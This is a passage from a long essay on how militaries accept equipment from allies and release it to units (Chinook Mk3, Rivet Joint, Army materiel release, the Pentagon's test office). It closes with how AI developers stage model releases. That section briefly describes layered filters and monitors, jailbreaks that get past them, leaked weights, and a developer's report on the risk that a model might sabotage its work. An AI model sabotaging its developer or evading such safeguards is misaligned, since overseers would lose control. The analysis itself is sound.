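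The buyer also needs the underlying evidence if it plans to change anything. If the army connects the allied sensor to its own display, its engineers have to know what the sensor sends when it loses power or overheats, and a certificate won't include that information. An outside tester of an AI model who receives only the developer's summary has much the same problem.

### Eight Chinooks that met their contract

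In 1995 Britain ordered 14 Chinooks, large transport helicopters made by the American company Boeing. Six were Mk2as, which gave no trouble. The other eight, the Mk3s, were for special forces, and the Ministry of Defence wanted them to have longer range, night vision sensors and better navigation. They were to cost £259 million and enter service in November 1998, according to *Battlefield Helicopters* (2004), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor.

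The trouble began when displays for the weather radar and other new systems would not fit in the existing cockpit. The Dutch air force had Chinooks with a fully digital cockpit, but Britain could not afford one within the programme's budget, so the ministry chose a hybrid that kept some of the analogue instruments and added digital systems and displays.

Officials thought they could show that the hybrid was safe by pointing to its similarity to the Dutch Chinook's avionics (electronic systems). The contract therefore did not require anyone to analyse the software's code and documentation to British defence standards. But no other Chinook had this cockpit. Dutch experience could help show that the parts the two aircraft shared were safe, but not that this combination of old and new instruments worked correctly.

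Boeing delivered all eight helicopters by December 2001. They met the contract and in some respects exceeded it, but Britain could not show that their flight instruments met British standards. Pilots could fly them by day or night, but only above 500 feet, clear of cloud, and by looking outside instead of relying on the displays. The auditors concluded that these restrictions left the helicopters useful only for limited flight trials.

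British engineers wanted the source code because flight tests can miss a rare software fault. A display might give the correct height for hundreds of hours and then freeze after an unusual sequence of inputs. A pilot flying in cloud might not notice until too late. Engineers can look for such sequences by reading the code, without encountering them in the air.

In its *Report on MoD's Chinook helicopter programme* (2009), the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for Parliament, blames the ministry for buying the aircraft without securing this access. The criticism is fair, but access alone might not have been enough. One of the main avionics contractors later offered some software data, but the auditors warned that analysis would be slow and expensive and might still fail, because the older software did not suit the techniques engineers use to confirm that a design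 is robust. Before signing, the ministry needed to establish whether it could obtain the code and whether anyone could analyse it.

The helicopter also lacked 45 of the 100 elements the ministry had listed as essential. Of the 55 that the contract delivered, 23 came with any Chinook, such as the ability to carry troops. Officials had always expected to add some of the missing elements later, partly because the technology was immature. The ministry could find no record of why it had never ordered most of them, but lack of money seems to have played a large part.

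### Repairing the purchase

In 2004 the National Audit Office estimated that bringing the Mk3s roughly up to the standard of the existing fleet would cost an extra £127 million, and that they would enter service from mid-2007. The ministry examined 12 options and that June chose a more ambitious one, called Fix to Field, which would have made the aircraft airworthy and fit for special operations. The first detailed price was unaffordable, and long negotiations followed.

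Then Britain decided to send more troops to Afghanistan, and needed ordinary transport helicopters quickly. In March 2007 the Ministry of Defence cancelled Fix to Field and decided to convert the Mk3s to a standard close to that of its older Chinooks, a project it called Reversion. It did not consult Boeing first, and the estimated cost later rose by 70 per cent. The ministry argued that asking Boeing would have revealed its doubts about Fix to Field before it had made a decision. It signed the conversion contract, worth $115 million, on 14 December 2007.

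The auditors had mixed views of this choice. The National Audit Office's *Ministry of Defence*, a notice summarising its 2008 report, accepts that Reversion would make the helicopters available two years earlier. But the auditors called Fix to Field "well planned, technically mature, and affordable", although it would have cost £85 million more, according to the trade publication FlightGlobal. If Afghanistan needed transport helicopters at once, the ministry's decision seems reasonable. The more serious mistake was spending years settling the original repair. The auditors concluded that Reversion would have been unnecessary if the ministry had moved faster.

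Boeing delivered the first converted helicopter on 30 November 2009, and FlightGlobal reported that all eight were due by the end of 2010. The National Audit Office put the total cost at £422 million, or nearly £53 million per helicopter. This includes some interim work on other Chinooks, but not the later cost of keeping that work in service.

As an interim measure, the ministry fitted the older Chinooks with a night-flying kit that had thermal imagers, moving maps and night vision goggles. The work took nine months and cost about £70 million, and in some respects the kit was better than the Mk3's own equipment. But it made the helicopters harder to fly, and the command that operated them rated it a key safety risk. The ministry kept using it because some important missions were impossible without it.

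So Britain accepted the risk of a heavy pilot workload but refused the risk that the Mk3's displays would mislead pilots. This can be consistent, because pilots can describe a heavy workload and train for it, whereas nobody could say how likely the displays were to mislead them. But people who need a grounded aircraft can still be in danger without it. The Public Accounts Committee thought the helicopter shortage had forced troops in Afghanistan to make more dangerous journeys by road. The ministry replied that until mid-2006 commanders had enough helicopters and flying hours for their needs.

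In the government's formal response, HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes on the Fourth to the Sixth* (2009), the ministry said it would no longer place a contract until it had arranged access to essential source code or found another way to assure safety. It would also count a refusal of access against a bidder. These rules are sensible, though a foreign government's export controls can still prevent a willing company from sharing its code.

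The committee also told the ministry to make fewer changes to equipment it buys off the shelf. The six ordinary Chinooks support this advice. The ministry agreed to keep changes to a minimum, but said some changes were unavoidable because Britain faces different threats and uses equipment differently. It refused to review its recent purchases to see how often modifications had caused trouble. Such a review could have shown whether the Chinook failure was unusual.

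### Rivet Joint and the missing evidence

Britain next had almost the opposite problem with Rivet Joint, an American aircraft that collects radio and radar signals. It ordered three under a project called Airseeker. The United States gave Britain "unprecedented and total" access to the secret signals equipment, according to an American official quoted in AIN's *Rivet Joint Airworthiness Questioned by UK* (2013). British crews flew with American squadrons while they waited for their own aircraft.

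Britain had therefore secured the kind of access it lacked with the Chinook. It also stayed close to the American design, so the American record applied much more directly. But the three aircraft began as tankers built about 50 years earlier, and Air Marshal Simon Bollom, who was responsible for the air force's equipment, had warned that the design evidence a modern regulator expects "may be limited, or not exist at all", FlightGlobal reported.

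The Military Aviation Authority had to judge whether the aircraft was safe. Britain set up this regulator after a Nimrod patrol aircraft crashed over Afghanistan in 2006 and a review criticised the ministry's safety oversight. In an annual report, the authority described the "archaic heritage of the basic design" as a potentially serious challenge for certification. The ministry told AIN that a three-month review in early 2012 had found gaps in the technical evidence.

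FlightGlobal described a possible solution. The authority could draw on the US Air Force's decades of experience with the aircraft. The authority and the "duty holders", the people in the service responsible for the fleet's airworthiness, could then accept some extra risk because the aircraft's work was so important.

An ally's long operating history can be strong evidence for a small fleet. Suppose 20 American aircraft had each flown 800 hours a year for 40 years, or 640,000 hours in total, without a certain kind of fatal failure. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate is probably no higher than one failure in about 213,000 hours. Three British aircraft flying at the same pace would fly 48,000 hours in 20 years. Even at that failure rate, they would have only about 0.2 such failures on average over the 20 years.

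The calculation assumes a constant failure rate, which is doubtful for old aircraft. Metal cracks with age, and wiring insulation can become brittle. The past 40 years may therefore be a less reliable guide to the next 20 than we would expect from the number of hours. The British would also have to copy American inspections and repairs, because the record depends on the aircraft's maintenance as well as its design.

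The first aircraft arrived at its British base in November 2013 and stayed on the ground for months. It received interim approval to fly in May 2014, according to a Defense News report that dervish (2014) reposted in *RAF Rivet Joint*, an aviation forum thread. The interim approval suggests that the authorities accepted the American record as enough to begin flying, but not as a full substitute for the missing evidence.

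### Recognising another authority

Military regulators can save work by assessing each other once, instead of starting again with every aircraft. One authority examines the other's legal powers, independence, staff and technical standards. If satisfied, it recognises the other's findings within a defined scope, which might cover design approvals but not approvals of maintenance organisations. Through the European Defence Agency, European defence ministries have agreed common airworthiness requirements and a shared set of questions for these assessments.

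Recognition covers the foreign authority's work, so the buyer must still compare its own aircraft and intended use with those the authority assessed. The British policy in the 2009 Treasury Minutes requires the aircraft's systems to have a certificate already and the foreign authority to demonstrate its competence. The British safety case must then address any differences in use and environment, and show that the remaining risks are tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that reducing them further would take disproportionate effort or cost.

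Even if Britain had fully recognised the Dutch authority, that would not have been enough to clear the Chinook Mk3 to fly. The Dutch did not fly the hybrid cockpit, so there was no Dutch certificate for Britain to accept.

Even within one country, the armed services may judge an aircraft separately. The US Department of Defense requires an airworthiness assessment for every air system its military departments use, but each department follows its own policy. A foreign buyer therefore needs to know which department approved an aircraft, and for what. Before 2004, Britain's three services shared regulations but applied them separately. The Army released the Islander, a small reconnaissance aircraft, several months before the air force did.

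The separate reviews only partly duplicated each other, since a helicopter that is safe in a field may not be safe on a ship. But a small fleet may not justify separate reviews. The Royal Navy flew six Lynx and eight Gazelle helicopters that belonged to the Army. Britain made the Army's aviation director responsible for their airworthiness, although the helicopters worked mainly at sea.

### The F-35's joint test team

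Allies take part in the F-35's tests instead of reading the results later. The United Operational Test Team, which has members from the United States, Britain and Australia, stopped work on the 30R08 software in 2024 because of the faults described earlier. Membership lets Britain and Australia see such problems directly and ask for evidence that matters to them.

Countries that rely on the team's tests are also affected by its shortages. DOT&E says that a full trial needs eight properly equipped aircraft, and that the programme should plan and pay for 12 because some will always be under repair. Funding and contract delays have made this difficult. The team also completed only three of nine planned cybersecurity tests in fiscal 2025, mainly because it had lost staff. If all three countries rely on the same tests, none of them will have results from those the team did not complete.

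Figures from a shared service history can also be inaccurate. F-35 pilots sometimes have to restart the aircraft's mission systems in flight, which could have severe consequences in combat. DOT&E reports that pilots have often failed to mention these restarts afterwards, and the maintenance system can't record them automatically. The official reliability figures therefore understate the problem, and an ally that adopted them without correction would underestimate it too.

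A joint test team can't answer every question specific to one country. British F-35s carry some weapons that American ones do not, including the ASRAAM air-to-air missile. Britain needs evidence that those weapons work with each new software version, whatever the joint tests show about the rest of the aircraft.

### The 737 MAX

Civil aviation has relied on foreign certificates for much longer. Under an agreement between the European Union and the United States, each side leads the detailed review of its own manufacturers' aircraft, and the other checks selected points before issuing its own approval. European regulators accepted Boeing's 737 MAX airliner this way, after a review by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

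The Boeing 737 MAX had a new function called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Faulty readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on two flights, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Part of the failure was that the evidence did not match the final design. During development Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but important FAA staff did not know about the change. The Europeans relied on a valid certificate from an experienced authority, but the American review behind it had not fully examined the system Boeing eventually built.

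The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) suspended Boeing 737 MAX flights on 12 March 2019, a day before the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did. It then told the FAA that it would decide for itself whether to approve Boeing's changes, and would also review the design more broadly. EASA still used American data and worked with American engineers, but no longer treated American conclusions as sufficient.

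The FAA cleared the aircraft to return in November 2020, and EASA followed about ten weeks later, in January 2021. They agreed on most of the repair, but EASA let crews disconnect a persistent false stall warning, which could distract them in an emergency, and temporarily barred certain high-precision approaches. The delay was short partly because EASA had enough specialists to run its own review alongside the FAA's. A smaller authority might have had to choose between trusting another regulator and grounding the aircraft for much longer.

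### Sharing the proximity fuze

An ally's help can also limit the buyer's freedom to use a weapon. In 1940 British scientists were working on a proximity fuze, a tiny radio set in the nose of a shell that would detonate it near an aircraft, so that gunners would no longer have to hit the target or guess when the shell should explode. Britain gave its research to the United States, which had more capacity to develop and manufacture the fuze. American engineers then had to make glass radio valves that could survive being fired from a gun.

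The US Navy began pilot production of the fuze after a trial in early 1942 in which only about half the fuzes worked. This was a reasonable standard for an anti-aircraft shell, because most ordinary shells missed, and a fuze that worked half the time could still be a large improvement. American warships were using the fuze in combat by January 1943.

The Allies kept the proximity fuze away from battlefields on land because a shell that failed over German territory might land intact, whereas failed shells sank at sea. Germany could then copy the fuze and fire it at British and American bombers. A mistake by either country would have hurt both, so it made sense for them to decide together. In the summer of 1944 gunners used the fuze against flying bombs attacking England, where unexploded shells fell into the sea or onto friendly ground.

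The Combined Chiefs of Staff, the joint British and American military command, agreed in late 1944 to allow the proximity fuze to be used over land in Europe. That December, Allied artillery fired it in large numbers against the German offensive in the Ardennes. The enemy could still capture the fuze, but Germany probably had too little time and industry left to copy it and produce it in quantity.

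## Who may release equipment, and on what conditions

Most equipment needs approval from someone less senior than the proximity fuze did. The US Army calls this approval materiel release. Until someone grants it, any new vehicles in a unit's yard still belong to the programme office, and the unit can't put them into service.

### Three tests and one signature

The U.S. Army's 2013 regulation *Type Classification, Materiel Release, Fielding, and Transfer* required equipment to be safe, suitable and supportable before release. The programme's manager collected the evidence, and specialists from outside the programme certified it. The Army has since rewritten its rules, and details may have changed even before its new policy of 2026.

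A safety office certified that the equipment was safe. The safety file could include a health assessment, a safety confirmation from the Army's test command and, for anything explosive, proof that bomb disposal teams knew how to handle it. Some hazards, such as the risk from the scout vehicle's laser, could remain if the Army formally accepted them.

Suitability meant that the equipment did its job. The test command confirmed that testers had followed the approved plan and that the system had met its requirements. Other specialists checked its software, its reliability, the training for its crews and its connection to Army networks. A system that missed a requirement could still pass if the office representing its users accepted its actual performance and the Army's operations staff endorsed that decision. Engineers could also waive statistical proof of reliability for missiles and other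 items too expensive to test in quantity, but only if they judged the risk low. The programme could check reliability later on missiles in the field or in storage.

Logisticians could call equipment supportable only if they found that units would have the spare parts, tools, manuals, trained mechanics and money to keep it working. A scout vehicle with an excellent sensor could fail this test if nobody in the field could repair it.

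The manager then recommended a type of release, and a commander in Army Materiel Command usually signed it. The signer was normally the head of the organisation that would maintain the equipment in service, and so had a good reason to refuse anything hard to maintain. A deputy could sign in the commander's absence, but for most equipment the deputy had to be at least a brigadier general or the civilian equivalent. If the test command, the Army's senior logistician or one of the certifying specialists objected, and the signer could not resolve the objection, it went to the head of Army Materiel Command.

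There were exceptions. The programme office for training simulators released its own equipment, and so did the one for chemical and biological defence.

### Full, conditional and urgent release

The Army could release equipment before it had passed all three tests, but it then had to limit who received it. These are the main terms in the U.S. Army's 2013 regulation:

| | Full | Conditional | Urgent |
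|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Every certificate that applies | The same, except for listed shortfalls that the specialists accept | A validated need, a safety assessment and a list of known problems |
| Permitted users | Any unit entitled to the equipment | A stated quantity, place and use, with written acceptance from a general in the receiving command | Units deployed or about to deploy, on the same limits and with the same acceptance |
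| Expiry | None | The programme should reach full release within three years | Normally the end of the operation |
| Plan for removing restrictions | None needed | A "get-well plan" with a date for each repair | No full plan, but network certificates within a year |

Suppose the Army gives the scout vehicle a conditional release while its sensor still fails in heavy rain. The get-well plan would name the fault, the specialist who raised it, a workaround such as ordinary optics in bad weather, the expected repair date, and whether the programme had money for the repair. The specialist would have to agree before the manager could close the item. If the repair slipped, the signing commander would have to approve a new date. The commander could also revoke the release if the receiving command refused to wait, and crews would then have to stop using the vehicle at once. The Army could release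 more vehicles on the same terms only if the shortfalls had not got worse.

These conditions were strict, but a full release did not prove that anyone had fixed the original problem. If attempts to follow the plan failed, the Army could still convert a conditional release to a full one, provided that the equipment met its safety requirements and the signing commander decided that the shortfall could not be eliminated. This is sensible when crews have learned to work within a minor limit.

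The Army accepted much weaker evidence for urgent release because the unit faced danger without the equipment. The regulation barred managers from using urgent release to meet budget obligations, recover lost time, give units early training or avoid the normal process. Once the need had passed, the Army could turn the equipment into a regular programme and work towards full release, keep it for future emergencies, or stop supporting it.

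A fourth type, training release, let Army schools receive prototypes or equipment with major parts missing so that instructors could prepare courses, but it did not allow anyone to take that equipment to war.

Each increment was supposed to have its own release, so the Army could release the scout vehicle first and the sensor years later. New software also needed a materiel release if it changed more than a quarter of the code, altered an outside connection or affected safety. Smaller changes went through a shorter process. If a unit had an urgent software problem, a response was due within 72 hours if possible, and a fully tested version had to follow within a year.

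### The interim release of 2002

In December 2002 the U.S. Army's logistics chief signed the *Policy for Interim Materiel Release (IMR) to Approved Units*, which restricted early release mainly by specifying which units could receive equipment. It covered Stryker brigades, new units built around a wheeled armoured vehicle, and a formation called the Digitized Corps. The Army's operations chief could add other units. The policy applied only to systems that had not reached Milestone C, the review at which a programme gets permission to start production.

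These units could borrow the equipment for up to a year, even if they were not at war. The signing commander could extend the loan twice, by up to a year each time. When a system reached Milestone C, it had to receive a conditional or full release or go back to its developer.

The Army required less evidence than for a full release. A safety office still had to describe the hazards, and aircraft still needed a statement of airworthiness, but the test command's evaluation could come later if it was scheduled in the get-well plan. The developer also had to sign a comparison of the system's current capabilities with what the Army had asked for. A general in the receiving command signed an agreement that listed the restrictions and settled who owned the equipment, who would repair it and what would happen if the unit deployed with it.

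Limiting an armoured vehicle to a few brigades makes a mistake easier to reverse. The developer knows where every vehicle is, can send its own mechanics, and can take the vehicles back without leaving the rest of the army short. A government that approves an AI developer's customers by name restricts access in a similar way, though software is easier to copy than a vehicle.

The list of units was a fairly weak limit, because one senior officer could add to it. The expiry date was probably more useful, since it forced a review every year even if nobody complained.

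### The policy of July 2026

The Army has now transferred release authority for all its programmes to portfolio acquisition executives, McCallum (2026) reports in *Army Signs Streamlined MRP Aligning Authority with PAEs to Accelerate Capability Delivery*. Each executive runs a group of related programmes and is responsible for delivering them. The acquisition reform of November 2025 created these posts, and the Army set up six in January, according to Edwards (2026) in *Army Seeks to Accelerate Capability Delivery With New Materiel Release Policy*.

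The steps before the signature have also changed. A programme first judges how much risk it can tolerate, based on how urgent the need is, how long the equipment should last, how many units will get it and how complex it is. It then chooses the relevant requirements from a library. Finally, it agrees with the safety, test and logistics specialists on the evidence they will need.

Agreeing on the evidence early is a clear improvement, for the same reason that an army should choose its pass rule before starting a trial. Specialists also find it harder to delay a good system by asking for a new test in the final month.

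The library is harder to judge. The 2013 regulation already told specialists to tailor the requirements with each programme office, so it was not quite the "rigid checklist" that McCallum contrasts with the library. The practical difference is that someone must now argue for including a requirement rather than for removing it, so a programme is more likely to miss a hazard that nobody thought about.

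The Army tried the method in a six-month pilot that began in autumn 2025, with 26 programmes divided between a participating group and a control group. According to a photograph caption in McCallum's article, 14 programmes participated, which would leave 12 controls. The Army compared the groups' timelines, workload and outcomes, and McCallum calls the result "a clear success".

However, the article gives no results for the control group, no average time saved and no count of problems found after delivery. It also does not explain how the Army assigned programmes to the groups. If the participating programmes were simpler or more urgent than the controls, they might have finished sooner under any rules. McCallum is also the Army's lead official for materiel release, so the account comes from someone responsible for the process.

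The only specific figure is in the caption, according to which the new process sped up Launched Effects, a programme that buys small drones, by more than eight months. Soldiers in Alaska received one of its short-range drones in May 2026. If the caption is right, they would have waited until at least January 2027 under the old process. That date was still in the future when the article appeared, so the saving must rest on a forecast or on the usual time for such a programme. The old process may have been that slow, but a forecast by people who want a reform to succeed needs support, and the article provides none.

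Even complete results from the pilot would leave the main question open. Six months is long enough to tell whether paperwork moves faster, but a shortage of spare parts or early wear in a part may take years to appear.

### Delivery and approval in the same hands

An executive responsible for delivering equipment has a reason to approve its release. A late delivery shows up immediately on a scorecard and can reduce managers' bonuses, while a fault may appear only after the executive has moved to another job.

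The Army responds that the people accountable for a programme should also have the authority to release its equipment. A commander outside the programme could delay a release without being accountable for the soldiers who went on using older equipment. The new executives are responsible for cost, schedule, safety and upkeep, so they can weigh a missing certificate against the danger of waiting. McCallum adds that equipment used to get stuck in reviews that senior leaders did not know about.

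I find this persuasive for delays over paperwork. If a manual needs one more edit, the person who wants the vehicle delivered is well placed to approve its release. It is less convincing when the test command thinks a sensor doesn't work, because the executive may have promised a delivery date and would have to break that promise to agree with the command.

Two programme offices released their own equipment before 2026, so the new arrangement has precedent. Evidence on whether they released more faulty equipment than other offices would be useful, but McCallum does not discuss these offices.

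Under the 2013 rules, if a specialist refused to certify something and the objection was not resolved, it went to a senior commander outside the programme. The rules also required a general in the receiving command to accept the known problems before a conditional or urgent release, which gave a say to someone whose soldiers would bear the risk. McCallum describes early agreements with specialists and says that the Army's safety and test organisations helped to design the process, but does not explain who settles disputes now or whether the receiving general must still agree.

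### The separate check on production

Materiel release determines whether soldiers may use a system, and is separate from the decision on how fast factories may build it. American law requires major weapon programmes to begin with low-rate production, which supplies units for testing and gets the production line working. For the scout vehicle, this might mean building 40 of the 400 first.

Military users then try these production vehicles in an operational test. The Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, reports to the defence secretary and Congress on whether the test was adequate and whether the system is effective and suitable for combat. The department can't approve full-rate production until Congress has the report.

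If the test reveals a serious fault, the army has 40 vehicles to repair instead of 400. The department can still go ahead after a bad test report, but it must then defend that decision to the legislators who approve its funding.

Under the 2013 Army rules, a system needed full release by the time of the full-rate production decision, unless the Army's top acquisition official approved going ahead with a conditional release. Before that decision, units could receive vehicles from low-rate production under a conditional release.

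Congress created the test office in 1983, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The office must approve test plans and report results for programmes expected to spend more than $525 million on research and development, in 2020 dollars, or more than $3 billion on procurement. Those thresholds come from Military Times' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (2025).

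Some important programmes skip the sequence, as the missile interceptors did. Programmes on the rapid route, the middle tier of acquisition, are also outside the office's formal mandate, and in February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of about 110 of them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

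In May 2025 Pete Hegseth ordered the test office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and to end contractor support within seven days. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that he wanted to remove redundant work that the law did not require, and that the department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Anonymous sources told Military Times that another motive was leaders' anger about the office's plan to oversee Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defence project.

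GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. Breaking Defense, describing the same review, reports 126 posts before the cuts, 106 of them filled. GAO's table may leave out divisions that the reorganisation abolished.

Staffing has recovered unevenly. Cyber testing is back to nine of its ten posts, but the land warfare division, which would presumably oversee a scout vehicle, went from 19 posts to four and has regained only one.

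The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after four years at 237 or more. Some of the drop was ordinary turnover, as programmes finished testing, merged or ended. The office removed other programmes because it decided they no longer needed its oversight.

Staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they now had more programmes to assess, some in fields they did not know well. Military Times reported that electronic warfare was one gap in their expertise. Ending a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. The staff worried that the armed services might use the rapid route to avoid some tests, and that weapons with unrecorded shortfalls could reach troops.

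GAO's review does not identify any fault in a fielded weapon that the office missed because of the cuts. This is only slightly reassuring, since the cuts also removed people who might have found such a fault. GAO acknowledges that the changes streamlined some processes. Congress asked the office to report on the effects within 60 days of its 2026 spending law, but had not received the report by May.

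The loss of rank may matter as well as the loss of staff. The old deputy directors had roughly the standing of a two-star general when they dealt with the services. Hegseth's order eliminated those posts, and more junior staff took on the work in addition to their own. They are in a much weaker position to tell a general that a weapon has failed its test.

On 30 July 2026 the office moved 25 years of unclassified annual reports behind a login for people with a military access card. The official reason, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), is that adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. Two members of Congress objected, and Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) notes that the law requires the office to publish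 these reports online.

Hiding the old reports now probably protects very little, because foreign governments had years to copy them. The security argument is stronger for future reports, since an enemy could learn something from a list of faults. But keeping those reports secret would also make it harder for voters, and for soldiers without access to the network, to find out that a weapon has failed its tests.

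## How AI developers release a model in stages

An AI developer mostly writes its own release rules, runs most of the tests and makes the final decision, whereas the US Army's release rules apply to equipment from many suppliers, who don't write them. Governments have begun to ask large AI developers to publish their release rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But OpenAI (2026) says its own Preparedness Framework is still the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

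### What a developer can restrict

A developer can set each of these controls separately:

| Control | Narrow release | Wide release | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | A few named organisations | Anyone with an account | Yes, by closing accounts |
| Safeguards | Filters stop most security work | Filters stop only obvious attacks | Yes, by tightening the filters |
| Tools and inputs | Text only | Web browsing, running code, images and files | Yes, by switching them off |
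| Amount of use | A small daily quota | Almost no limit | Yes, by lowering the quota |
| Weights | They stay on the developer's servers | Anyone can download them | No |

According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company offers the same underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Fable is for general use and has safeguards that block or limit risky work in cybersecurity and biology. Only organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos. On one test of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 75.3 per cent. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where the safeguards intervened, so the safeguards made little difference to ordinary users on that test.

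The safeguards work in layers. Under an October 2024 plan that Anthropic (2026) still publishes, the company first decides which customers may have looser settings. For everyone else, one filter scores each request and another scores the answer as the model writes it. A model that is cheap to run then scans conversations afterwards and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model. When someone finds a jailbreak, a trick for getting past the safeguards, staff retrain the filters to catch it. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos users for 30 days by default because the later checks require records.

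A quota makes it hard to search a million programs for flaws, but it does little to stop someone who needs a single dangerous answer. The model's access to tools can matter more, because a model that can run code can try an attack, read the error message and try again.

The reversible controls can't undo harm that has already happened. If a developer closes a criminal's account, it stops further use, but the criminal still has any attack program the model wrote. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can no longer stop further use, because anyone can run a copy without the filters or monitoring, or retrain it so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. The developer can publish a safer version later, but it can't delete the old one from other people's computers.

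Weights can also leak before the developer plans to publish them. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service. The weights leaked 12 days later. In early 2023 Meta sent the weights of its LLaMA language model to researchers who had applied, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. Both companies had meant to limit access at first, but they could not recall the weights after the leaks.

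### GPT-2 in four sizes

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters, or weights. It published versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI could not withdraw a version once it was published, so it controlled the risk by starting with the least capable.

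In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI says it feared people would use the larger versions of GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of the field, describes the delay in releasing them as an attempt to give OpenAI time to test for bias and prepare for misuse, and to give the public time to get used to the idea of machines that write.

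Between stages, OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse and worked with outside researchers. A team at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's text. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. The 774-million version, which OpenAI had released by August, was therefore nearly as credible in this survey as the largest. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95 per cent of the largest version's text, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone.

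OpenAI found minimal evidence of misuse and cited this as one reason for publishing the two largest versions. It also cited the benefits it had seen and what it had learned from its partners.

Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity and complained that they could not check its claims without the full model. The delay became less useful in August 2019, when two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the largest version, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. Others could download that copy during the last three months that OpenAI withheld the original.

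The lack of misuse does not show who was right, because the delay may have given people time to prepare, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous. The experiment required few resources and OpenAI learned something from it, but OpenAI judged each step on several broad factors and set no threshold in advance that would have stopped the next release.

### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

Since 2023, developers have tried to fill that gap with capability thresholds. A developer chooses a level of dangerous ability in advance and tests each new model against it. If the model may have reached that level, the developer must strengthen its safeguards before release. Unlike a high score on the military's readiness scale, a high score on these tests counts against release. The research organisation METR introduced the idea, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve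 developers with such a policy.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that can improve itself. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for example by automating the discovery and use of software flaws. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems without human help. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

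OpenAI may soon replace these rules. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting them and that new monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no new framework between 7 October and 9 November, so the 2025 version was probably still in force.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection, and the company plans its safeguards around them.

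Anthropic used to have the clearest rule. Its 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the next threshold or the stronger safeguards were already in place. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, and it is now at version 3.4. The current version begins with recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's own obligations centre on a roadmap of safety goals and on regular Risk Reports, which estimate the combined danger from all its deployed models.

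| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2, April 2025 | 3.4, July 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Main evidence | Tests, expert assessment and a review of the safeguards | A Risk Report that argues from numbered claims | Tests against each critical level and a review of the safeguards |
| Who decides | Company leaders, after advice from an internal safety group | Company leaders, while an outside trust can request external review | Internal governance bodies |
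| If rivals are less careful | It may relax its safeguards, on stated conditions | It need not pause unless it has a significant lead | Its early 2025 version said that following the framework might depend on what others did |

Anthropic activated part of its policy in November, shortly before its stock market listing, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a machine-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report.

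### What counts as enough evidence

A threshold rule is safer if safeguards apply unless tests rule the danger out, because poor testing then delays release. If safeguards apply only after tests prove that a model is dangerous, a developer that tests poorly can release sooner. OpenAI has used the safer version. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said that, based on tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out the Critical level for its upcoming Astra model.

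Testers can rule out an ability only if they have tried hard to elicit it. Suppose a model completes an attack on 20 per cent of attempts. It will usually fail a test that allows one attempt, but an attacker who can make ten independent attempts and recognise a success has an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic methods such as taking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of badly underestimating its models was low.

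As models get stronger, it becomes harder to show that they remain below a capability threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and depended on judgements "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage Anthropic's work.

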